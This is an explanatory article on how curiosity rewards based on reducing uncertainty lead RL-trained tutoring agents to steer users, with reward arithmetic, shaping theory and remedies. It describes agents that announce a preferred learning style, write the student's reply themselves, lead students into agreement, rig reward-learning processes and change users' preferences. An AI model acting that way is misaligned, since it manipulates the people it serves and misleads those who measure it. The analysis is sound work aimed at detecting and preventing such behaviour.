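# How rewards for reducing uncertainty lead dialogue agents to steer users

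## What the agent is trained to do

A dialogue agent is a language model that holds a conversation over several turns, such as a tutor or a health coach. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's conversations and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers add a second score for curiosity, which rewards the agent for finding out what kind of person it is talking to so that it can adapt the rest of the conversation to that person. This second score causes problems when it measures how certain the agent has become about the user but ignores whether the agent is right.

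In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that plays a teacher, with a second language model as the student. One version of the teacher earned a reward for certainty about the student's learning style. It began a lesson on the circulatory system by asking how the student preferred to learn. The student answered, "I love stories and games," and suggested a story about a video-game character. The teacher replied, "Perfect! I actually prefer hands-on learning too," and proposed building experiments, although neither had mentioned hands-on learning before. The student went along with it ("I learn best when I can actually do things"), and the lesson continued with playdough, a pump and a balloon.

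Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", but a plainer name is steering. It means moving a user, or the record of a user, towards a type other than the one the user began with or stated. Anyone who designs a curiosity reward, or judges an agent trained with one, needs to know why steering increases the reward, how to detect it, and how much they can infer about it from a good automatic score.

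### Why developers reward curiosity

Without a curiosity reward, the agent learns only from the task reward, a single score for the whole conversation, given at its end. Scoring the whole conversation avoids having to judge each turn on its own, which can be difficult. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), who built the teaching task that Wan and colleagues use, point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a chatbot should usually answer a question directly. When it knows too little to answer well, asking for details may be better. A rater who sees only that turn can hardly tell which is better, because it depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it.

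A single reward at the end of a conversation cannot separate good turns from bad ones. If a teaching agent asks an excellent question in its first turn and lectures badly in its sixth, one number has to cover both. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a paper on training models to question their users, makes the same criticism of rewards that come only at the end. A curiosity reward comes after every turn, so a useful question earns credit at once. On their project page, Wan and colleagues report a fitness-advice task in which agents with a curiosity reward picked the right exercise plan up to 87.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for an agent with the task reward alone.

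Developers' second reason concerns whose preferences the task reward represents. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model is trained to predict which one they will prefer. Developers pool the comparisons without giving the reward model any information about who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context" and gives the example of a chatbot for American students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback therefore produces a chatbot that seldom mentions the grant. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

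Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that such a reward model ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins when people compare it with the others. A comparison records which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose that 80% of the chatbot's users are high-income, and that if the grant is dropped, each of them gains 1 point and each of the other users loses 10. The average user loses 1.2 points, but dropping the grant still wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher.

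Later work makes the same point. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, so a model that learns from the average will be direct with everyone. According to *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a group's influence grows with its share of the data, and an agent that acts in many steps can repeat the resulting bias at each step.

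The majority argument may not apply to the teaching task, because Wan and colleagues draw the student's learning style at random for each training conversation. If the draw is even, there is no majority to favour. The weakness of the task reward is instead that it does not depend on the student's learning style. Shani and colleagues used a language model, Gemini, in place of human raters and instructed it to favour a teacher who presents the material clearly and enthusiastically and a student who feels free to ask questions and to disagree. The instructions don't mention how the student likes to learn, so a cheerful playdough lesson can satisfy them as well as a cheerful story. If the curiosity reward counts only certainty, no part of the agent's reward depends on getting the student's learning style right.

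### Four models and one turn

Wan and colleagues published their paper in April 2025 and revised it in July 2025, changing the result tables. The model sizes and settings below come from the April version.

Training uses four language models, but only one of them, the policy, learns. The policy writes the agent's turns, and its prompt includes only its role as a teacher and the topic of the lesson. The simulated user writes the student's turns. It is a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and its prompt specifies how it likes to learn. The reward model, another Gemma of the same size, reads the finished conversation and produces the task reward. The user model, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each type of user.

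A user type is the hidden trait that the agent should discover. The teaching task has two types, and Wan and colleagues treat a student's type as fixed for the whole conversation. One type likes hands-on activities. The paper describes the other as liking "lecture-based learning" in one place and "story telling" in others. The prompt for the user model combines both descriptions: these students like to listen while a teacher tells a detailed story and explains. The training program has access to every simulated student's true type because it wrote that type into the student's prompt.

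A stated preference is what the user says they want during the conversation, and it can differ from the user's type. The student in the circulatory-system lesson stated a preference for stories in its first reply and for doing things in its second, though the prompt that told it what to like had not changed. Anyone who checks an agent for steering has to record both the type and the stated preference, because an agent that follows the latest stated preference may be following one that the agent itself caused.

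The belief is the user model's set of probabilities at a given turn. At the start of a lesson, it might be 50% for stories and 50% for hands-on work. The policy then writes its first line, perhaps a question about how the student likes to learn, and the simulated user replies that it likes stories. The user model reads the conversation again with both new lines, and the belief moves to, say, 90% for stories and 10% for hands-on work. The training program then computes the curiosity reward for the turn based on how certain the belief is, how far it has moved, or how much probability it gives to the true type, depending on the design.

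The conversation continues like this for up to ten rounds, and then the reward model scores the whole conversation. Training adds the task reward to the curiosity rewards, which Wan and colleagues multiply by 9.0 in the teaching task. It then adjusts the policy to make lines that led to a high total more likely. Training does not change the other three models.

Entropy is the usual measure of how uncertain a belief is. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

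H(b) = −Σ b(u) ln b(u)

Here b(u) is the probability of type u under the belief, and entropy is measured in nats. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two types. A 90/10 belief has 0.325 nats, and a belief that puts all the probability on one type has zero. In the imagined turn above, the teacher's question and the student's answer together reduced uncertainty by 0.368 nats.

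A belief of 90% for stories has the same entropy, 0.325 nats, as a belief of 90% for hands-on work. If the student's type is stories, the first belief is nearly right and the second is badly wrong, yet a reward for low entropy is the same for both. The policy also writes about half of the text that the user model reads, so it can make the belief more certain either by asking a good question or by talking as though the answer were already known.

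### Where the idea comes from

Curiosity rewards began outside dialogue. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) trained simulated agents on tasks where the ordinary reward is very rare, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They added a reward for information gain, which is how much each new observation changed the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. They traced this principle to older research on curiosity and surprise. Wan and colleagues cite this work as their model, but they reward changes in the agent's beliefs about the user instead of the environment.

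The derivation in *VIME* assumes that an action by itself leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged and that only the environment's response can shift them. This holds for the car, because pressing the accelerator reveals nothing about the slope until the car moves. The assumption fails in a conversation because the action is a sentence, which the user model takes as input. When a teacher writes that it prefers hands-on learning "too", that word implies that the student prefers it, and the belief can shift before the student replies.

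Researchers used information gain as a reward in task-oriented dialogue, where a system helps somebody book a table or find a hotel, before the field moved to large language models. *What Does the User Want?* (Geishauser, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presents FeudalGain, a system that keeps a probability for each thing the user might want. In the paper's example, the system starts with no information about the price range and asks about it. The user says, "Something cheap please." The system now gives "cheap" a probability of 50%, and the question earns a reward of 1.0. The system then asks the user to confirm, which raises the probability to 95% and earns 0.22. The ordinary reward is −1 for each of these turns, because every turn carries a penalty and another part of the system says goodbye before giving the address the user asked for. The information-gain reward credits the two sensible questions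 even though the conversation fails for other reasons.

Geishauser and colleagues warn that designers should apply this reward only to actions that seek information. Otherwise, when a user volunteers something, the system may be rewarded for an unrelated action it took just before. Wan and colleagues' loop has no such restriction and gives a reward after every turn, whether the teacher asked a question, told a story or stated a preference of its own.

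Later in 2025, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) described a more cautious design, a health coach with a bonus for falling entropy about which of four types the user belongs to. The types combine high or low health literacy with high or low confidence in one's own abilities. In the simulation, the coach receives the bonus in the first two turns only, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The policy has little room to steer users, since it chooses which tool to use and whether to be brief or detailed, while the language model stays frozen. The larger weight raised the share of simulated users who reached their goal from 93.5% to 97.0%. With either weight, the coach settled on a type earlier, at between 5.7 and 5.9 turns instead of about 6.4. Its accuracy about the type was 0.050 without the bonus, 0.075 with the smaller weight and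 0.045 with the larger one, so it decided sooner without clearly being right more often. Ozolcer and Bae also ran a pilot with seven real users, but they tested the bonus only in the simulator.

Some newer designs tie the per-turn reward to the correct answer. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards an agent when the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises and gives no reward when that probability falls, so the agent gets no reward for growing more certain of a wrong answer. The training program needs the correct answer to compute this reward. The answer is easy to get for a simulated student, because the program wrote the student's type into the prompt, but much harder to get for a real one.

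## Choosing the reward: what each formula pays for

The formula for the curiosity reward determines whether training needs the student's true type. Wan and colleagues compare six formulas in the July 2025 version of their paper. Each computes a reward from b, the belief before the teacher's line, and b′, the belief after the student's reply. Three also use the true type, u*, which makes them grounded rewards. The other three use only the user model's probabilities.

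Five of the six rest on simple scores of a belief. With n types of user, the scores are:

- accuracy: A(b) = b(u*) − 1/n
- log-accuracy: L(b) = ln b(u*) + ln n
- certainty: C(b) = ln n − H(b), where H is the entropy

The constants make each score zero when the belief gives every type the same probability. With two types, accuracy ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and certainty from 0 to 0.693. Log-accuracy has the same maximum as certainty but no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability of the true type approaches zero.

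Acc and Ent reward the level of a score after each turn. DiffAcc, DiffLogAcc and DiffEnt reward the change in a score during the turn. InfoGain rewards the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, a measure of how far the probabilities moved. The formulas for change contain a discount factor, γ, which is 0.95 in the teaching task. Training multiplies a reward by γ for every turn of delay, so later rewards count for less.

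### One lesson under six rewards

Suppose a student's true type is stories, the belief starts at 50/50 between stories and hands-on work, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. In one version of the lesson, the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, the student mentions stories, and the belief moves to 90% for stories. In the other, the teacher talks as though the student had asked for hands-on work, the student goes along with it, and the belief moves to 95% for hands-on work and 5% for stories.

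| Reward | Formula for one turn | Honest question | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acc | A(b′) | +0.40 | −0.45 |
| DiffAcc | γA(b′) − A(b) | +0.40 | −0.45 |
| DiffLogAcc | γL(b′) − L(b) | +0.588 | −2.303 |
| Ent | C(b′) | +0.368 | +0.495 |
| DiffEnt | γC(b′) − C(b) | +0.368 | +0.495 |
| InfoGain | Σ b′(u) ln[b′(u)/b(u)] | +0.368 | +0.495 |

The grounded rewards all penalize steering, and DiffLogAcc's penalty is almost four times its reward for the honest question. The ungrounded rewards are about a third higher for steering than for asking. This difference comes from the assumption that steering produces the more certain belief. If the belief after steering had reached only 90% for hands-on work, Ent, DiffEnt and InfoGain would have given 0.368 in both versions.

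The policy interacts with many students, so its average reward matters more than its reward for any one of them. Suppose half of the students like stories and half like hands-on work, and the policy pushes the belief to 95% for hands-on work for every student. DiffAcc then gives +0.45 for half of the students and −0.45 for the rest, averaging zero. DiffLogAcc averages −0.830. DiffEnt gives 0.495 for every student, more than the 0.368 the policy would get by asking each one an honest question.

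DiffAcc and DiffLogAcc also differ in how they score weak evidence. Suppose a vague remark makes it 70% likely that a student prefers stories. If the belief settles at 70%, the average accuracy score is 0.08. If the teacher inflates the belief to 95% on the same evidence, the average rises to 0.18, so a reward based on plain accuracy rewards exaggeration even though it uses the true type. Log-accuracy penalizes exaggeration, with an average of 0.082 at the honest 70% and −0.241 at the inflated 95%. Statisticians call a score "proper" if reporting the honest probability gives the best average result, which is true of log-accuracy but not of plain accuracy.

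### When certainty can stand in for accuracy

A designer who has no true labels might hope that certainty is a reasonable substitute for accuracy. Sometimes it is, and rewriting the certainty score makes the condition visible:

C(b) = Σ b(u) [ln b(u) + ln n]

The expression in brackets is the log-accuracy score the belief would receive if u were the true type. Certainty is therefore the average of these scores over all types, weighted by the user model's own belief. Unlike DiffLogAcc, DiffEnt doesn't compare the belief with the student's true type.

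The two scores agree on average when the belief is calibrated, meaning that among all the conversations in which the user model gives a type 95%, that type is correct 95% of the time. With two types the gap is easy to compute. If the user model gives a type probability b, and students in such conversations really have that type with frequency q, certainty exceeds the average log-accuracy by

(b − q) ln[b/(1 − b)]

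The gap between the two scores is zero when b equals q, and also when b is 50%, because both scores are then zero. For a calibrated belief of 95%, both scores are 0.495. If the belief is still 95% but only half of the students have the type that the user model predicts, certainty stays at 0.495 while log-accuracy averages −0.830, a gap of 1.325. The policy that pushes everyone towards hands-on work gets these last scores.

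Calibration depends on the conversations as well as on the user model. A developer could test the user model on ordinary lessons and find that its 95% beliefs are right 95% of the time. But training then changes what the teacher writes, so the test no longer covers the text the user model reads. Lowering the user model's confidence helps only a little. In the July 2025 text, Wan and colleagues divide its raw scores by a "temperature" of 5.0 before converting them to probabilities, which turns a 95% belief into one of about 64%. This shrinks the reward for certainty, but a belief that leans towards the wrong type still does so.

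Calibration is secure when the training program can compute the correct belief itself. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes tasks in which the reward is based on an exact belief that the simulator can verify, regardless of the belief the agent writes down. This isn't possible for a conversation about learning styles, because nobody has a formula for how likely a story-loving child is to say "I learn best when I can actually do things".

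### Long conversations and changes of mind

Acc and Ent also let a policy collect more reward by talking for longer, even when the belief is true, because they reward the level of the score on every turn. Suppose the teacher finds out in the first turn that the student likes stories, and the belief then stays at 90%. Without discounting, Acc gives 0.40 on every turn, for a total of 1.2 in a three-turn lesson and 4.0 in a ten-turn lesson. With the weight of 9 that Wan and colleagues use, the seven extra turns add 25.2, whatever the teacher does in them. DiffAcc gives 0.40 once and then nothing until the belief changes again.

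Ent is never negative, so an extra turn never lowers the total reward. But Acc turns negative when the agent gives the student's true type less than even odds, so an agent that has misread its student can gain by ending the lesson early. Wan and colleagues observed longer conversations when training with level-based rewards. Limiting the bonus to the first turns, as Ozolcer and Bae did with their health coach, removes the incentive to prolong the conversation.

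InfoGain rewards any change in the belief, whatever its direction. If the belief goes from 95/5 to 5/95, the user model is exactly as certain as before, so DiffEnt (with γ at 1) gives no reward. InfoGain gives 2.65 nats, seven times its reward for the honest question, and gives 2.65 again if the next turn moves the belief back. It also rewards sudden shifts more than gradual ones. A belief that goes from 50% to 90% in one turn earns 0.368 nats, but the same change with a stop at 70% earns 0.199 in total.

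Such swings would be rare if the user model applied Bayes' rule with accurate knowledge of how each type of student talks. Its average future belief would then equal its present one, so a 95% belief could drop to 5% in at most one conversation in 19, and the total information gain over a lesson could not average more than the starting entropy of 0.693 nats. A language model prompted to classify a transcript is not bound by this limit. If a policy found lines that flipped the model's belief on every turn, the information gain over ten turns would total about 24 nats.

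Wan and colleagues' weights for their exercise task are consistent with the rewards differing in scale. According to the July 2025 text, they multiplied InfoGain by 0.1; Acc, Ent and DiffLogAcc by 1.0; and DiffAcc and DiffEnt by 5.0. In the teaching task, all six had the same weight. A smaller weight limits the damage from swings in the reward, but it also reduces the reward for good questions.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

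Reinforcement learning researchers have long used rewards for change, and there is a theorem about them. In lecture slides on that theorem, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

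The slides model the problem as a row of steps. Each step has a penalty of 1, a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that steps forward and then back gains 1 in total, and it can repeat this forever. If stepping back also removes the bonus of 3, the agent loses 2 on each pair of steps and does better by going to the goal. A policy that swings the belief back and forth under InfoGain exploits the same gap as the bicycle, because InfoGain has no penalty for undoing a change.

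Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave the general rule. The designer assigns a score, called a potential and written φ, to every state that the agent can be in, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The same policies are then best with or without the extra reward. Shaping changes the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, −φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form might make a worse policy look best. Acc, Ent and InfoGain lack the required form. The three rewards for change also lack it as listed in the April 2025 text of Wan and colleagues, because that list omits γ, although the paper includes it when stating the theorem.

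If shaping doesn't change the best policy, its use is to speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several learning algorithms the extra reward has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each state is. The potential therefore makes the learner favor some states from the start. Wan and colleagues propose their own rewards for a similar reason, as they hypothesize that shaping makes a good policy easier to learn.

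A teacher cannot observe the student's type, so their application needs one more step, for which they cite *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013). In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, part of the state is hidden and the agent acts on a belief about it. Eck and colleagues defined the potential as a function of the belief, and one of their potentials measures certainty, much as DiffEnt does. They tested the idea on RockSample, a standard puzzle in which an agent on a grid checks rocks of unknown quality, earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving. Shaping helped most when the agent could plan only a few moves ahead. The best potential encouraged the agent to become certain about all the rocks before it left.

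The two-page abstract covers planning, where the agent already has a model of its environment, and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. This gap is smaller than it seems, because the user model computes the belief from the conversation alone. A score of the belief is therefore also a score of the conversation, and the original 1999 theorem applies to it. However, the theorem allows any potential, so a count of the exclamation marks in the transcript would satisfy it as well as a score of certainty.

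Some newer designs deliberately depart from the required form. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models revise their answers after reading one another's. Rewarding only improvement would give nothing to a model that was right and stayed right, so half the reward is for improvement and half is for the level reached, both measured against the correct answer. The half based on level would again give agents a reason to prolong the exchange wherever they could.

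*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* instead removes the negative rewards. If a designer did the same with DiffAcc, an agent would receive 0.40 twice when a belief rose from 50% to 90%, fell back to 50% and rose to 90% again. The paper's reward also includes an efficiency term, which may discourage such loops.

### Why the theorem did not protect DiffEnt

DiffEnt has the required form, with certainty as its potential, but agents trained on it still steered users. This can happen because the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policies for the task reward, and in the teaching task that reward does not depend on the student's type. If a good story and an equally good experiment earn the same task reward, a teacher who respects a request for stories does no better than one who ignores it, and shaping with a valid potential does not change that.

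RockSample is different because the rocks affect the task reward. An agent that convinces itself that a bad rock is good will sample it and lose 10 points. The teaching task has no equivalent of the bad rock, so false certainty doesn't reduce the task reward.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, supply a useful way to put this. They extend the 1999 theorem to potentials that depend on everything the agent has learned so far, and they define the value of information as the increase in future reward that the information makes possible. An agent that watches television may learn a great deal, but the value is zero if none of it helps the agent earn more. By this definition, knowing the student's learning style is worth almost nothing in the teaching task. (It may be worth a little, if students who get what they asked for sound more engaged and the reward model notices.)

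Lidayan and colleagues also define reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the combined reward "to the detriment of" the real one. Steering a student towards playdough does not lower the task reward, so it would not count as reward hacking by this definition, and a proof that a reward cannot be hacked would not rule it out. Wan and colleagues similarly blame the steering on a task reward that ignores personalisation, and conclude that the curiosity reward must be grounded when the task reward does not depend on the user.

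Making the task reward depend on the user helps only if the program calculates the reward from the user's true type. In their theorem, Wan and colleagues define the task reward as the average of the rewards for each user type, weighted by the probability that the belief gives to that type. Under this definition, a teacher who has led the user model to classify a student as liking hands-on work would receive a high task reward for a hands-on lesson, whether or not the student likes such work. The exercise task avoids this problem in practice because the program compares the agent's final recommendation with the correct plan for that simulated user.

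A tie does not explain why training moved towards steering. Part of the explanation may be that the theorem describes optimal policies, whereas real training stops before reaching one. If shaping works as a head start, DiffEnt gives it to confident beliefs, whether true or false, and a task reward that is the same for both will never correct this. The way Wan and colleagues chose their final models also favours steering. For the teaching task, according to the July 2025 text, they took several checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) with the highest curiosity reward from the first 30,000 training steps and kept the one with the best conversation quality. With DiffEnt, a checkpoint that steers successfully has a good chance of passing the first selection.

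### The bonus left at the end

The tie also breaks for a mathematical reason. When the rewards for change are added up over a whole conversation of N turns, the scores in the middle cancel, and two terms remain:

γᴺφ(b_N) − φ(b₀)

Here b₀ is the belief at the start and b_N is the belief at the end. The policy can't affect b₀. In a task that never ends, the b_N term goes to zero as N grows. But a conversation ends, and the policy affects b_N, so the b_N term can change which policy is best.

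Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without shaping, the agent should choose the first. With shaping, it compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and chooses the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode stops, even if it stops only because it has reached a step limit. The last turn then subtracts all the shaping reward that the earlier turns added. He also points out that Eck and colleagues had proved their guarantee only in the limit of an endless task.

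The formulas that Wan and colleagues give for the rewards do not set the final score to zero, and the paper does not discuss the point. Taken as written, DiffEnt leaves a bonus for being certain at the end of the lesson. With a weight of 9, a discount of 0.95 and ten turns, the bonus for complete certainty is

9 × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.693 ≈ 3.7

In the earlier example, a lesson that ended with the belief at 95% for hands-on work would keep a bonus of 2.7, and one that ended at 90% for stories would keep 2.0. Discounting also shrinks the task reward, which arrives at the end. Compared with the task reward at its face value, complete certainty is worth about 5.9 points. Whether this is a lot depends on how differently the reward model scores a good lesson and a mediocre one. If it gives a steered lesson and an honest one the same score, any bonus is enough to decide between them. The bonus is also larger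 for short lessons, at about 5.3 for complete certainty after three turns, so DiffEnt favours making the user model certain quickly and then ending the lesson.

DiffLogAcc also leaves a term at the end, but this one favours the student. A ten-turn lesson is left with a bonus of 3.2 if it ends with 90% belief in the true type, and a penalty of 12.4 if that belief is 5%. Setting the final score to zero, as Grześ proposes, would remove both this term and the bonus for false certainty. The theorem would then hold exactly, and the best policies would be the same as under the task reward alone, which here does not depend on what the student likes. In such a task, the accuracy rewards can make listening to the student part of the best policy only by breaking shaping's guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

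## Finding the ways to raise the reward without learning about the user

Under an entropy reward such as Ent or DiffEnt, a policy can raise its reward by making the user model confident without learning anything about the student. It can cause the user model to make wrong inferences from the conversation, lead the student to say things they otherwise wouldn't, or change what the student likes.

Wan and colleagues print in full a photosynthesis lesson that shows the first two ways, taught by a policy they trained with DiffEnt. The teacher asks whether the student wants to learn about photosynthesis and then writes the student's reply itself: "I prefer interactive learning!" This can mislead the user model, which now has a stated preference to read before the student has said anything. The student's real reply asks for stories and games. The teacher then leads the student by proposing a role-playing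 simulation and later a model of a plant, and the student agrees to everything ("I'm all for it!").

This experiment could not show a student changing, because the simulated student's type stays in its prompt throughout. A real student who likes stories might come out of the same lesson preferring experiments. A new lesson the next day, with a teacher who simply asks how the student wants to learn, could show whether the preference had changed.

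| Route to a confident belief | What the policy alters | What the student asks for the next day | Does a correct belief prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the user model | How the user model reads the conversation | Stories | Yes |
| Leading the student | What the student says during the lesson | Stories | Yes |
| Changing the student | What the student likes | Hands-on work | No |

### A correct belief does not drift on average

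A correct belief here means one that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Wan and colleagues start from this rule in their theory, but their prompted user model does not apply it. If the teacher writes line a and the student gives reply o, the rule is

b′(u) = P(o | u, a) b(u) / P(o | a)

P(o | u, a) is the likelihood, meaning how often students of type u give that reply to that line, given the conversation so far. P(o | a) is the same frequency for all students together, weighted by the current belief. To find the average next belief, multiply b′(u) by the probability of each reply and add up the results. P(o | a) cancels, which leaves

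Σₒ P(o | a) b′(u) = Σₒ P(o | u, a) b(u) = b(u)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. The average next belief therefore equals the current one, whatever the teacher's line is. This property is called conservation of expected evidence.

The teacher can still learn. Suppose the belief starts at 50/50, the teacher asks an honest question, and 90% of each type name their real preference. Half of the conversations move to 90% for stories and half to 90% for hands-on work. The average stays at 50%, yet every belief is 0.368 nats more certain. A policy that brings the belief to 95% for hands-on work with every student moves the average from 50% to 95%, which a correct belief would never do. (The average covers the whole mix of students. Among those who really like stories, the belief in stories rises to 82% on average in this example, and it falls by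 the same amount among the others.)

The proof depends on several premises, and steering can raise the reward if any of them fails. The student's type must stay the same during the turn. The likelihoods must match how students talk, and the starting belief must match the real mix of types. The calculation must also account for the agent's own words. The policy's only input is the conversation, so its choice of words adds no information about the student. When the teacher says that it prefers hands-on learning "too", a correct calculation would leave the belief unchanged until the student replied, and would then treat the reply as an answer to a leading remark.

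### How much a student's agreement should count

Children often go along with a teacher's suggestion whether or not they would have chosen it. Suppose that a student has asked for stories and the belief in hands-on work is down to 10%. The teacher proposes an experiment anyway. If 95% of hands-on students and 90% of story students would agree to it, the belief after the student agrees should be

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

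Agreement raises the belief only from 10% to 10.5%, because almost everyone agrees. A refusal would be more informative, lowering it to 5.3%. The two resulting beliefs average 10% when weighted by how often each response occurs, as the proof requires.

A classifier that treats agreement as a preference might instead assign a 90% probability that a student who agrees is a hands-on student. Going from 10% to 90% would be justified only if hands-on students were 81 times as likely to agree as story students, but here they are 1.06 times as likely. Since 90.5% of students agree, the average probability across all students would rise from 10% to at least 81%, even if the classifier assigned zero to every student who refused.

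The same error can give a leading proposal as much reward as an honest question. Starting from a 50/50 belief and the same rates of agreement, the proposal reduces entropy by only 0.0046 nats on average when the likelihoods are correct, about one-eightieth of what the honest question achieves. But if the classifier assigns 90% probability to hands-on work whenever the student agrees, an entropy reward gives 0.368 nats for each agreement, the same as for an honest answer. Repeating the proposal may then raise that probability further.

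The prompt that Wan and colleagues gave their user model does little to keep it from treating mere agreement as evidence of a preference. It includes two example conversations with the right classification. In one, a student asks for stories and the teacher doesn't understand the request. In the other, a student asks for something hands-on and the teacher says there may not be time. Both students volunteer a preference that the teacher has not suggested, so their words are good evidence. Neither example shows a student who merely accepts a proposal. The prompt does say that the student's preference "is consistent across the conversation", but not whether an early request should outweigh later agreement. The examples alone do not establish how the model scores agreement, though the DiffEnt lessons suggest that agreement was enough to earn a reward.

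Nobody knows these likelihoods for real children, but a simulated student is a language model, so the training program could in principle compute how probable the same reply would have been under the prompt for each type. The resulting belief would be nearly exact for the simulated student, but it would still be wrong for a real child who agrees more readily than the simulated student does.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

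A more general version of the problem arises when an agent learns its goal while acting on what it has learned so far. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child does better if the parent answers "banker".

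If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's behaviour changes the expected outcome of the learning. In an unriggable process, the expected outcome is the same whatever the agent does, which is equivalent to conservation of expected evidence. A stricter property is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot affect, so asking can only reveal them. This would be true if the parents always agreed. A correct belief about a student's fixed type also qualifies.

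Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's score, whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, because a banker's 10 points minus 1 is still more than a doctor's 1. An agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple agent on a small grid where both parents would say "doctor". As long as it asked neither, its score was an even mixture of the two goals, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9. Under the doctor goal, which either parent would have given it, its true score was −0.1. A tutor whose task reward is averaged over its own belief, as in the theorem of Wan and colleagues, could have the same reason not to ask a student whose answer would make the lesson harder.

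The child prefers one answer because that career is worth more, but an entropy reward favours neither type in itself. The policy therefore gains most from the type whose probability in the user model is easier to raise. If students agree to experiments more readily than to listening, that will be the hands-on type.

A stable average belief does not rule out manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. It would normally be rewarded for winning, but before the toss it can change the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that the reward favours white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the change because losing on purpose is easier than winning. In the teaching task, a policy could make every student who prefers stories sound like a hands-on learner,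 and vice versa. With equal numbers of each, the average belief would stay at 50% while every individual belief was wrong, and an entropy reward would be as high as if they were all right. A test for drift in the average belief would miss this, so an auditor also needs to compare the belief about each student with that student's actual type.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by something the agent cannot affect. An agent told to follow the instructions that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago cannot affect them, but one told to follow whatever is in the envelope an hour from now can write the instructions itself. The goal can also be defined as what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, which the agent cannot affect either. Similarly, a tutor could be scored against the preference that the student had before the lesson, or would have given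 to a neutral questioner.

The remedy has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". An AI tutor, for example, should let students correct it and change their minds. But the more its standard for a good lesson depends on what students say during the lesson, the more it can gain by influencing what they say.

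### Changing the student

An accurate user model does not prevent a policy from changing the student, because the model will correctly predict the result. Suppose that half of the students arrive liking stories and half liking hands-on work. The teacher runs enthusiastic experiments with everyone, and 80% of the story students come to prefer them. Now 90% of all students like hands-on work. A user model that accounts for how persuasive these lessons are can assign each student a 90% chance of liking hands-on work without using any of their replies, and it will be perfectly calibrated.

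The proof of conservation fails here because the type is no longer fixed. If P(u′ | u, a) is the probability that the teacher's line turns a student of type u into one of type u′, the average belief about what students like afterwards is

Σᵤ P(u′ | u, a) b(u)

The teacher's line no longer drops out of the calculation. In the example, the entropy reward is 0.368 nats for every student, the same as for an honest question, even though the teacher has learned nothing about the state any of them arrived in.

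An accuracy reward does not solve the problem unless the designer also decides when to measure the student's type. In this example, log-accuracy averages 0.368 when measured against what students like after the lesson, which counts the converted students as correct identifications, and −0.511 when measured against what they liked on arrival. For real applications, Wan and colleagues suggest training the user model on people's behaviour and "final choices (e.g., clicks)". If those choices come after the conversation, the agent has had a chance to influence them, so a reward based on them can favour changing the user even though it looks grounded.

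Training on simulated students who cannot change does not prevent steering either. A policy that insists on hands-on work because this shifts the user model's belief will also insist on it with real students, some of whom may change as a result. The training program would not record that effect.

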